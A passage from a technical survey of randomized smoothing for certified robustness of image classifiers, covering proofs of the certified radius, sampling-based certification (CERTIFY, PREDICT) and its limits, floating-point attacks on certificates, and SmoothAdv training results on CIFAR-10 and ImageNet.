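Salman and colleagues remark that both lemmas give the same guarantee when the gap between p_A and p_B is small. The first row shows that this is true only with the sharper constant. Near ½, Φ⁻¹ has a slope of √(2π), so Lemma 2 gives a radius of about 1.25σ times the gap. Lemma 1 gives the same radius with the sharper constant, but only about 0.63σ times the gap with the stated one.

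Even with the sharper constant, the remark holds only when both scores are near ½. With many classes, the gap can be small while both scores are far from ½. If p_A is 0.11 and p_B is 0.10, the sharper constant gives a radius of 0.006 and Lemma 2 gives 0.014.

The margin is at most 1, so the radius from Lemma 1 is at most 0.31 with the stated constant or 0.63 with the sharper one. The radius from Lemma 2 has no upper limit.

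More noise lowers the Lipschitz bound, but it also makes images harder to classify, which lowers p_A. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. The classifier with σ = 1 did best at a radius of 3, where it certified 12% of the images.

### Cohen and colleagues' proof

Cohen and colleagues had derived the same radius earlier in 2019 by a different method. They fix the whole perturbation δ at the start. Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier returns A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Among all base classifiers with this property, they find the one that returns A least often for noisy copies of x + δ.

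The noisy copies of x and x + δ follow Gaussian distributions with the same shape but different centres. At a point z, the ratio of the second density to the first grows exponentially with δ · z, so it is constant on every plane perpendicular to δ. The worst base classifier returns A where this ratio is lowest, because those points add the most to p_A relative to what they add to the probability of A at x + δ. These points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

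This reasoning follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from, and the lemma shows that the best test thresholds the ratio of their densities. Here the base classifier serves as the test.

For noisy copies of x + δ, the worst base classifier returns A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius from Lemma 2 for two classes.

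In both proofs, the worst-case classifier is a half-space. Cohen and colleagues show this for the whole perturbation at once, whereas Salman and colleagues show it for an infinitely small step and then add up the bounds for each step. The resulting bound is just as tight, because the same half-space is the worst case at every point along the path.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem compares the probabilities of mutually exclusive classes. It also covers soft base classifiers, since it allows a random base classifier, and a soft one can draw a class according to its probabilities. Lemma 2 applies separately to each function with values between 0 and 1, so it can also compare unrelated outputs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem follows from the more general Lemma 2.

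### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a radius larger than R from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these probabilities at x whose smoothed version changes its prediction. With two classes, this base classifier is the half-space classifier from their proof. With more than two, it returns A on one side, B on the other and the remaining classes in between. The proof assumes that p_A and p_B add up to at most 1, as actual class probabilities do.

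They also conclude that the perturbations one can certify from the probabilities form exactly an ℓ2 ball, so one cannot use these probabilities to certify a longer perturbation in any direction.

For a particular base classifier, however, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true radius. Suppose the input is one number, σ is 1, and the base classifier returns class 2 between −0.66 and 0.66 and class 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, 49% of the noisy copies fall in the middle band, so the smoothed classifier predicts class 1 with p_A = 0.51, and the certified radius is 0.025. But moving x in either direction reduces the share of noisy copies in the band, so the smoothed classifier predicts class 1 for every input and the true radius is infinite.

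By contrast, smoothing a two-class linear classifier does not change its predictions, because its decision regions are half-spaces. The certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary for every σ.

A larger certificate therefore requires more information about the base classifier, such as the gradient of the smoothed score. A half-space has the steepest gradient that Lemma 2 allows, so a measured gradient below that limit shows that the base classifier is not a half-space. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies certificates that use both the score and the gradient.

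### Earlier and parallel forms of Lemma 2

Mathematicians knew the inequality behind Lemma 2 from studying the heat semigroup, before anyone used it for classifiers. The heat semigroup is a family of operations P_t that describe how heat spreads. In Euclidean space, applying P_t to a function f averages f over Gaussian noise of variance 2t, so P_t f is a smoothed score with σ² = 2t.

*On gradient bounds for the heat kernel on the Heisenberg group* (2007) proves that

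|∇P_t f| / I(P_t f) ≤ C/√(2t),

where I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) and C is a constant that depends on the space. The paper's subject is a curved space called the Heisenberg group, but in ordinary space C is 1. The right side is then 1/σ, and the inequality is exactly the slope limit in the proof of Lemma 2.

The function I also appears in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that, among all regions with Gaussian probability p, half-spaces have the smallest boundary, with size I(p). According to *A semigroup approach to Finsler geometry* (2016), Bakry and Ledoux extended this inequality to a large class of curved spaces. They compare each space with a line that carries a Gaussian distribution, so the number of dimensions does not appear in the result. *Semigroup Properties for the Second Fundamental Form* (2009) gives the semigroup version, from which the inequality follows as t goes to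 infinity.

Bakry and Ledoux also proved a simpler gradient bound, which *On the role of Convexity in Functional and Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2008) calls a reverse Poincaré inequality. For Gaussian noise in Euclidean space, the slope of f̂ is at most the standard deviation of f over the noisy copies, divided by σ. If f lies between 0 and 1, this bound is at most √(p(1 − p))/σ. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, that gives 0.099, compared with 0.027 from Lemma 2. Both bounds shrink as the score approaches 1, but this one shrinks more slowly.

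In machine learning, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) derived the result in parallel with Salman and colleagues. The paper is about saliency maps, which score each pixel by its importance to a prediction. A small perturbation can distort such a map without changing the predicted class. Levine and colleagues scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and average the map over Gaussian noise.

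Suppose a pixel has an averaged importance of a. Levine and colleagues prove that no perturbation of size up to ρ can move it below another pixel whose averaged importance is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − 2ρ/σ).

This is the radius formula solved for the second score. With a = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the limit is 0.68, so the pixel still ranks above every pixel whose initial importance is at most 0.68. The importances of two pixels are not probabilities of exclusive events, so this result requires the more general form of the theorem.

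*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the lemma to networks that output a list of features instead of a class. It uses a robustness score between 0 and 1 and guarantees that a perturbation of size ε lowers Φ⁻¹ of the averaged score by at most ε/σ. If the averaged score is 0.9 and ε is half of σ, the averaged score stays above 0.78.

### Smoothing a model that is already Lipschitz

Averaging never raises the Lipschitz constant of a model that already has one. Add the same noise δ to two inputs x and y. The distance between x + δ and y + δ is still ‖x − y‖, so the two outputs differ by at most L · ‖x − y‖ for every δ, and so do their averages:

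|f̂(x) − f̂(y)| ≤ E|f(x + δ) − f(y + δ)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

This argument works for any noise distribution and any norm. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (2024) applies it to a more general family of random processes.

Averaging may not lower the Lipschitz constant of scores without upper and lower limits. For example, the function 100x has a slope of 100, and its average over the noise is again 100x. The bounds of Salman and colleagues therefore apply to averaged votes or probabilities, but not to averaged logits.

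A smaller Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a larger radius, because averaging can also shrink the margin or change the prediction. If a base classifier returns class 2 between −0.1 and 0.1 and class 1 elsewhere, an input with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 added falls inside that band at most 16% of the time, so the smoothed classifier predicts class 1 even inside the band.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) points out that if f is Lipschitz, it cannot be the step function that makes the average steepest, so the smoothed score has a smaller bound. Delattre and colleagues calculate that bound. The worst case is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 with slope L, the Lipschitz constant of f. In the middle of the ramp, the slope of the average is L times the probability that the noise keeps the input on the ramp.

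For L = 2, the ramp is 0.5 wide. With σ = 0.2, the noisy input stays on the ramp with probability 0.79, so the slope after averaging is 1.58. The base model's constant alone gives a bound of 2, and the sharper form of Lemma 1 gives 1.99. Delattre and colleagues show that the better of these two bounds can be reduced by at most 21%, which makes the certified radius about 26% larger.

For a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 5, the certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 27.2% with the network's own bound, 28.2% with the smoothing bound and 39.1% with the combined bound. All three figures use a single constant for the smoothed scores, so the comparison does not show that the combined bound gives a larger radius than Lemma 2.

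### Other norms and other noise

With Gaussian noise, the perturbations that can be certified from the smoothed classifier's probabilities form exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R. A perturbation's ℓ1 size is at least as large as its ℓ2 size, so R is also a certified radius in ℓ1. In ℓ∞, the certified radius falls to R/√d for an input with d numbers, and no better analysis of the same probabilities can increase it.

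A standard ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values, so √d is 388. To certify changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, a common test size, R would have to be 12.2. With σ = 1 and two classes, the base classifier would have to be wrong on fewer than one in 10³³ noisy copies.

Other noise can do better in other norms. Lecuyer and colleagues used Laplace noise for ℓ1, with a density proportional to e^(−|s|/b) for each number. Moving the input by δ changes the density of any noisy copy by a factor of at most e^(‖δ‖₁/b). The share of copies that do not return A starts at 1 − p_A and has to reach ½ before the prediction can change, which gives an ℓ1 radius of

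b · ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, b is 0.354. At p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.57, compared with 0.64 for Gaussian noise. At p_A = 0.99, it is 1.38, compared with 1.16 for Gaussian noise.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that some other noise might work as naturally for general ℓp norms. For ℓ∞, no noise distribution avoids the factor of √d. Let the noise have mean zero and an average variance of s² per number. The values may depend on each other in any way. Then:

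1. Give each of the d noise values a plus or minus sign and take their average. Over all patterns of signs, the variance of this signed average has a mean of s²/d, so for at least one pattern it is s²/d or less.
2. Use that pattern for a perturbation that changes every number by ε. It moves the signed average by ε.
3. Let the base classifier return A if the signed average of the change from x is at most 3s/√d, and B otherwise. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, it returns A for at least 90% of the noisy copies of x.
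4. If ε is larger than 4s/√d, the same inequality shows that it returns A for fewer than half of the noisy copies of the perturbed input. The prediction changes to B.

A lower bound of 0.9 on p_A therefore cannot by itself certify an ℓ∞ radius above 4s/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ/√d, so at this p_A a different distribution with the same variance could enlarge the radius by at most a factor of about three. In an ℓp norm with p above 2, the perturbation in the argument has size ε · d^(1/p), so the limit is 4s/d^(1/2 − 1/p). This limit falls more slowly than the ℓ∞ limit as d grows, and in ℓ2 it does not depend on d.

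For ImageNet pictures, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at p_A = 0.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 3, or three times the range from black to white. The base classifier would have to recognise 90% of its images through that noise. Only a certificate that uses more information about the base classifier than its class probabilities could avoid this requirement.

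## Certifying an averaged classifier from samples

Finding the certified radius of a smoothed classifier requires estimating p_A, the smoothed score of the predicted class A, by counting the base classifier's votes on many noisy copies of the input. The count may overstate p_A by chance, which could make the certificate false. Cohen and colleagues limit the probability of this with a procedure called CERTIFY.

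### CERTIFY and PREDICT

CERTIFY needs two sample sizes, n₀ and n, and a failure probability α. Cohen and colleagues use n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on n₀ noisy copies of the input and call the most frequent class A.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on p_A from this count. The limit exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α.
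4. If the limit is above ½, return A and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the most common class in a batch is often the most common partly by chance, so its count in that batch tends to be too high. If the class chosen from the first batch is wrong, CERTIFY will usually abstain, because the limit for that class is rarely above ½.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, the value of p_A at which a count this high or higher has probability α. For 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the limit is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if p_A were known to be 0.99. To certify any radius, A needs at least 50,490 votes.

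CERTIFY treats all the other votes as votes for a single class, so it fails to certify some inputs for which those votes are spread over many classes. If p_A is 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.05, the exact formula gives a radius of 0.76σ, but CERTIFY abstains. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that bounding the top two classes separately can certify such inputs, while using p_A alone makes it easier to keep a precise confidence level.

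PREDICT takes much less computation than certification but gives only the prediction. It compares the counts of the top two classes and returns the one with the higher count only if a statistical test rules out a tie. The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's prediction is at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

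An attacker can make PREDICT abstain more often. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may bring the top two classes too close to a tie for the samples to separate them. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the lead stays above some minimum. With two classes, for example, Lemma 2 guarantees that A keeps at least 60% of the votes within a radius 0.25σ smaller.

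### The cap on the radius

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If the true probability is p, all n votes go to A with probability pⁿ, which equals α when p = α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this limit is 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. The cap rises slowly with the number of samples:

| Noisy copies | Limit on p_A after a unanimous vote | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
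| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

The cap applies even to a base classifier that returns A for every input, whose true radius is infinite. No other confidence limit computed from the votes alone can raise it. If a method reported a limit above α^(1/n) after a unanimous vote, a classifier with p_A between those two values would produce unanimous votes with probability above α, and the limit would be wrong each time.

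With σ = 0.25, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is 0.95, so certified accuracy drops to zero at that radius however good the base classifier is. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy.

### What the failure probability means and what it costs

The failure probability is taken over the random noise, so for any fixed input, CERTIFY returns a false certificate in at most 0.1% of runs. Over 10,000 test images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average, which is why Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracy. The actual number may be lower, because a confidence limit that is too high produces a false certificate only if the prediction changes within the stated radius. The guarantee no longer holds if CERTIFY is rerun and the largest radius kept, since the failure probability could be almost 10% after 100 runs.

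Reducing α from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the cap for 100,000 samples only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The main drawback is that certifying each input takes 100,100 forward passes, compared with one for a 1-Lipschitz network. On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, CERTIFY took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, and certifying all 50,000 validation images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours.

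### Lipschitz constant, variance and margin

A hard vote for A has variance p_A(1 − p_A), whatever network produces it. Soft scores can vary less, and an average of less variable scores needs fewer samples. Delattre and colleagues connect this variance to the Lipschitz constant through the Gaussian–Poincaré inequality. For a differentiable function h of Gaussian noise,

Var[h] ≤ σ² · E‖∇h‖² ≤ σ² · L²,

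where L is the Lipschitz constant of h. A base model with a small constant therefore gives similar scores on all the noisy copies, and the confidence limit lies closer to the true average.

The inequality explains a tendency, but for most networks the bound σ²L² is too loose to be useful. The variance of a score between 0 and 1 is never above ¼, so the bound improves on this only if L is below 1/(2σ), which is 2 for σ = 0.25. Ordinary networks have no proven Lipschitz bound that low. The middle term may still be small, because it averages the squared gradient over the noisy copies instead of taking the worst case.

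Delattre and colleagues therefore use the variance measured in the samples. By the empirical Bernstein inequality, with probability at least 1 − α, the sample average exceeds the true average by at most

√(2S · ln(2/α)/n) + 7 · ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the sample variance. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this allowance is 0.021 if S is 0.25 and 0.006 if S is 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gives about 0.019 in both cases. For unanimous hard votes, S is 0 and the allowance is 0.0018, but the Clopper–Pearson allowance is only 0.0007. Bernstein's inequality thus lowers the cap from 3.20σ to 2.92σ.

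Soft scores can also shrink the margin. Two examples with two classes show that either kind of score can give the larger radius, before any allowance for sampling:

| A's score on the noisy copies | Average of hard votes | Radius | Average of soft scores | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 1 | unlimited | 0.6 | 0.25σ |
| 0.95 on 60%, 0.45 on 40% | 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.75 | 0.67σ |

The procedure that Delattre and colleagues propose, LVM-RS, chooses the conversion from logits to scores separately for each input:

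1. Run the base model on a first batch of noisy copies and store the logits.
2. Convert the logits with hard voting, softmax and sparsemax, each at 50 temperatures. Sparsemax returns the closest list of probabilities to the logits, so it can give unlikely classes a score of exactly zero.
3. Compute the radius for every combination and select the one with the largest.
4. Use that combination on a fresh batch to compute the final prediction and radius.

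LVM-RS was tested on an existing model by Carlini and colleagues, which removes noise from the image before classifying it. With the best σ at each radius, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points higher than with hard votes and Clopper–Pearson limits at radii from 0 to 1. At radius 0.5, for example, it rose from 58.3% to 60.2%. On ImageNet, the gains ranged from 0 to 2.3 points at radii up to 3. Running time barely changed on CIFAR-10 and rose from 6.5 to 7.0 seconds per image on ImageNet. The comparison changes both the scores and the confidence limit, so it does not isolate the benefit of lower variance.

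LVM-RS also has a weaker guarantee than CERTIFY. Its certificate at x applies only to the smoothed classifier that uses the conversion chosen at x. The procedure may choose a different conversion for a perturbed input and predict a different class, even if the certificate is correct. Using one conversion for all inputs would avoid this. The printed algorithm also uses the full α for each class, although the certificate needs the confidence limits for all classes to hold at once. Dividing α by the number of classes would fix this but widen the limits.

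### Newer ways to save samples

Many inputs don't need 100,000 samples. At p_A = 0.99, 1,000 samples typically give a radius of 1.98σ, or 86% of the radius from 100,000. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximate formulas for how the expected radius shrinks with fewer samples, improving on earlier work by Seferis and colleagues. One can use such formulas to choose n in advance without affecting the guarantee, because the final confidence limit is still Clopper–Pearson.

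Sampling can also stop once the radius is stable. An ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit assumes that n was fixed beforehand, so stopping when the votes are favourable can raise the failure probability above α. Confidence sequences, which Voráček applied to smoothing in 2024, avoid this because their limits hold at every sample size simultaneously. It is simpler to check at ten planned points with a failure probability of α/10 each, which lowers the cap for 100,000 samples only to 3.74σ.

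Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, replaces separate limits for the top two classes with a joint limit on their difference. This can keep the guarantee while wasting less of α. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points at the five smaller radii in the main table. The same table reports 53.8% certified accuracy at each of four larger radii, up to 4.5, although separate limits certify nothing beyond 2.5. These entries can't be right if both methods use the same α, because when every sample votes for the same class, a joint limit can recover only the part of the radius lost by splitting α.

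Liang's method for soft scores has a different problem. It averages Φ⁻¹ of the scores, but the radius depends on Φ⁻¹ of the average score. If a score is 0.5 on half of the noisy copies and 0.999 on the rest, the average of Φ⁻¹ is 1.55, while Φ⁻¹ of the average is 0.67. Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with a truncated series, which reduces the error but may not remove it, so the calculated radius may be too large.

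In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) use no noisy copies at deployment. They collect 10,000 votes for every training image and train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. They then use held-out images to find an offset that makes the surrogate's estimates of p_A low enough for all but a chosen share of inputs. The radius for a new image is σ · Φ⁻¹(estimate − offset), and computing it takes one forward pass.

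In their main experiments, Park and colleagues allow a failure probability of 25%. On CIFAR-10, their method certified the correct class at a positive radius for 70.3% of images, compared with 70.9% for sampling with the same failure probability. The method saves computation after about 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10, because each of the 50,000 training images needed 10,000 votes. But sampling needs far fewer than 10,000 votes per query at such a high failure probability. With 90 of 100 votes for A, the radius is about 1.1σ, compared with 1.27σ for 9,000 of 10,000.

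RRISE's guarantee is also much weaker than CERTIFY's:

- It holds on average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the held-out images, so the failures may be concentrated on certain kinds of image. CERTIFY's failure probability holds for every input separately.
- It covers the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and an attacker's perturbed image does not come from the distribution of the held-out images. No theorem prevents the surrogate from changing its prediction within the certified radius.

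### Rounding errors in the noise

When a computer adds noise to an input x and rounds the result, traces of x remain in the last digits, so the noisy copies of two nearby inputs may overlap much less than the proof assumes. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, exploit this with a base classifier that takes a single number and checks whether subtracting 210/255 and adding it back returns exactly the same number.

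Noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test almost every time, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255. This certificate is false, because the smoothed classifier makes a different prediction at 0, which is only 0.82 away. Neither more samples nor a smaller α would prevent the error.

The traces accumulate over the thousands of numbers in an image. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. It has 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, yet every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports rounding attacks on smoothed classifiers, but it does not study how their success rate relates to α, so some attacks may have succeeded because of the certification errors that α allows.

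As with Murray's tampered networks, the clearest danger is a model built to obtain a false certificate. For the ordinary image classifiers that Voráček and Hein tested, certificates that account for rounding were very similar to the usual ones. Their corrected procedure restores the guarantee for images with a fixed set of brightness levels and requires almost no extra computation. It assumes only a source of fair coin flips.

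## SmoothAdv: training a model for its averaged version

The Lipschitz bound of a smoothed classifier depends only on the noise level σ, so training cannot improve it. The certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to the predicted class. Training can enlarge this radius only by raising p_A.

An ordinary network has a low p_A because it was never trained on such noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to their base classifiers' training images. Salman and colleagues extended this with SmoothAdv, which searches for adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier during training and trains the base classifier on noisy copies of them. They use the same certification procedure as Cohen and colleagues, CERTIFY, so any gain comes from a better base classifier.

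Training at other points can improve the certificate at x, even though the certificate depends only on the votes at x. The ball that the attack searches contains x, so the lowest smoothed score in the ball is a lower bound on the score at x, and raising the lowest score raises this bound. The attack also keeps the loss from vanishing on easy images. If the smoothed score of the true class is 0.99, its cross-entropy loss is only 0.01. By Lemma 2, a perturbation of length σ can lower the score to 0.91, which has a loss of 0.10, and one of length 2σ can lower it to 0.63, which has a loss of 0.47.

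SmoothAdv does not guarantee that training will raise p_A. Salman and colleagues call it a heuristic, and the proof of robustness comes only from the smoothing applied after training.

### The loss of the average

Let F(x)_y be the probability that the base model gives to the true class y. SmoothAdv looks for the perturbed input x′ within distance ε of x that maximises

−log E[F(x′ + δ)_y],

where E is the average over the noise δ. This is the cross-entropy loss of the averaged prediction. A similar formula swaps the logarithm and the average:

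E[−log F(x′ + δ)_y].

This is the average of the losses on the individual noisy copies, and it can be very different. Suppose there are only two noise draws, on which the true class has probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. The separate losses are 0.01 and 4.61, with an average of 2.31. The table compares two ways in which an attacker could make things worse:

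| True-class probabilities | Averaged prediction | Loss of the average | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| 0.99 and 0.0001 | 0.495 | 0.70 | 4.61 |
| 0.50 and 0.01 | 0.255 | 1.37 | 2.65 |

Lowering the score of 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the average of the losses but barely changes the smoothed score. Lowering the score of 0.99 to 0.50 almost halves the smoothed score, but only the loss of the average is higher after this change than after the first. Maximising the average of the losses therefore mostly lowers the scores of noisy copies that the base model already gets wrong. Cohen and colleagues had tried that attack and found it ineffective.

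SmoothAdv attacks the average of the soft scores, although the certificate is for hard votes, because hard votes change in jumps and give the attack no gradient to follow. Salman and colleagues show that replacing each hard vote with a softmax gives the same objective. Multiplying the logits by a large factor β before the softmax would bring the soft scores closer to hard votes but make the attack harder to optimise. They use β = 1 and report that the adversarial examples they find also fool the hard classifier.

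### The algorithm

For each training image x with label y, SmoothAdv does the following:

1. Draw m noise samples δ₁, …, δ_m and start the attack at x̂ = x.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to x̂, of −log of the average of F(x̂ + δ₁)_y, …, F(x̂ + δ_m)_y.
3. Move x̂ in the direction of the gradient. If it is now more than ε from x, pull it back to the surface of the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken T steps, with the same noise samples throughout.
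5. Update the network's weights on the m noisy copies x̂ + δ₁, …, x̂ + δ_m, all with the label y.

Drawing fresh noise at every step would make the attack maximise a slightly different function each time. Salman and colleagues suggest that reusing the noise stabilises the attack. They also start training with ε = 0 and raise ε to its full value over the first ten epochs. Their projected gradient attack takes steps of length 2ε/T. As an alternative, they use DDN, which looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the one with the highest loss.

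Step 5 uses the ordinary loss on each noisy copy, so the weight update minimises the average of the losses. That average is never smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction, which the attack maximises, so reducing the average also limits that loss.

Step 2 uses a "plug-in" estimate, replacing the true average over the noise with the average of m samples. This estimate is biased because the expected logarithm of a sample average is lower than the logarithm of the true average. The bias disappears as m grows. With only one sample (m = 1), the two formulas above are identical. All the ImageNet models in the 2019 paper used m = 1, so their results are not evidence that the loss of the average is the better objective.

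The attack adds a lot of computation to training. With m = 8 and T = 10, it takes 80 forward and backward passes per image, and the weight update then takes another eight, while training on noisy images alone takes one forward and backward pass per image.

### Why the unbiased estimate did worse

There is a way to estimate the gradient of the smoothed score without bias. By Stein's lemma, it equals

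E[(δ/σ²) · F(x′ + δ)_y].

One can estimate the smoothed model's gradient by weighting each noise sample by the score it produces and averaging. This requires no gradients of the network, so it saves memory and works even for hard votes. But Salman and colleagues found that attacks using this estimate were weak, and they suspect its variance is too high.

A rough calculation supports them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a noise sample is about 55σ long. If F is close to 1, each term in the average is about 55/σ long. Averaging 128 terms reduces the random error to about 4.9/σ, but the gradient of a smoothed score is never longer than 0.4/σ, so the error is still 12 times that limit. Reducing the error to 0.4/σ would take about 19,000 samples for every step of the attack. The plug-in estimate avoids this problem because each of its terms is a gradient of the network.

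### Results in 2019

Salman and colleagues used the same networks as Cohen and colleagues, a 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110) for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one (ResNet-50) for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they varied σ from 0.12 to 1, ε from 0.25 to 2, T from 2 to 10 and m from 1 to 8, which gave hundreds of models. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 500 ImageNet images. The tables give the highest certified accuracy of any model at each ℓ2 radius, in percent:

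| CIFAR-10 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 30 | 19 |

| ImageNet radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 20 |

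Some figures in the paper's detailed tables differ from these summaries by up to three percentage points. For example, the tables list 43% for SmoothAdv on ImageNet at radius 1.0 and 10% for Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0.

No single model achieves all the figures in a row. The best CIFAR-10 model at radius 0.25 uses σ = 0.12, so it cannot certify any radius beyond 0.46. The model that certifies 38% of images at radius 1.0 uses σ = 0.5. It certifies only 51% at radius 0.25, less than the best model of Cohen and colleagues, and classifies 57% of unperturbed images correctly. Choosing the best of hundreds of models on the test images also inflates the figures slightly, but with 10,000 images this effect is far too small to explain gains of 11 to 16 points.

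On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of SmoothAdv models is higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models under attack. The SmoothAdv models are therefore more robust, not just easier to certify.

A few training runs failed completely. Their certified accuracy is about 10% at every radius up to the cap, which is what a classifier gets if it returns the same class for every CIFAR-10 image.

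### The attack size and the cost in ordinary accuracy

Like other adversarial training, SmoothAdv often lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, by an amount that depends mostly on ε. These CIFAR-10 models all use σ = 0.25, and the SmoothAdv models use a two-step attack with four noise samples:

| Attack size ε | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (Cohen and colleagues) | 75 | 60 | 43 | 27 |
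| 0.25 | 79 | 66 | 52 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 66 | 56 | 42 |
| 1 | 72 | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| 2 | 60 | 56 | 50 | 44 |

Training with small attacks improved every figure, including ordinary accuracy. Some of the improvement may have come from training on four noisy copies of each image or for a different number of epochs, rather than from the attacks. Larger attacks lowered accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones, but every figure was worse at ε = 2 than at ε = 1.

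More noise samples recovered some of the lost accuracy. With ε = 1 and the same attack, going from one sample to eight raised ordinary accuracy from 64% to 73% and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 59% to 65%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rose by only one point. Again, using more samples both improves the attack and adds noisy training images, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

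Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier on images without noise. They trained on the resulting images with and without added noise, and in both cases certified accuracy was lower overall than with SmoothAdv. This comparison used only m = 1, so it shows the value of attacking noisy copies but doesn't test the value of using the loss of the average. The best evidence for using that loss comes from attacks on trained models. With one noise sample, SmoothAdv was a weaker attack than one on the base classifier. It became stronger as the number of samples rose to 128, and additional samples made no noticeable difference.

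CERTIFY also abstains less often on SmoothAdv models. At radius 2.0, where the best models of both kinds use σ = 1, the abstention rate was 29.5% for Cohen and colleagues' model and 13.2% for the SmoothAdv model.

### Extra data and ℓ∞ perturbations

To supplement the CIFAR-10 training data, Salman and colleagues pre-trained some models on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and trained others with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary network had labelled. Either addition raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 73% to 80%, and combining them gave 81%. At radius 2.25, the best result rose only from 16% to 17%. Extra data evidently helps the network recognise images through moderate noise much more than through heavy noise.

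On CIFAR-10, the best SmoothAdv model had 86.2% ordinary accuracy and certified 68.2% of the test images at ℓ2 radius 0.435. This radius covers changes of up to 2/255, or only two brightness steps, in every pixel value. The best earlier certified accuracy, also from smoothing, was 63.8%. An ensemble by Wong and Kolter had certified 63.6% with no probability of failure, but its ordinary accuracy was only 64.1%. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv certified 38.2% against changes of up to 1/255, or one brightness step, compared with 28.6% for Cohen and colleagues.

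### Training without an attack: MACER

If the aim is a large certified radius, one can put the radius itself into the loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, add two terms:

- the cross-entropy loss of the averaged prediction;
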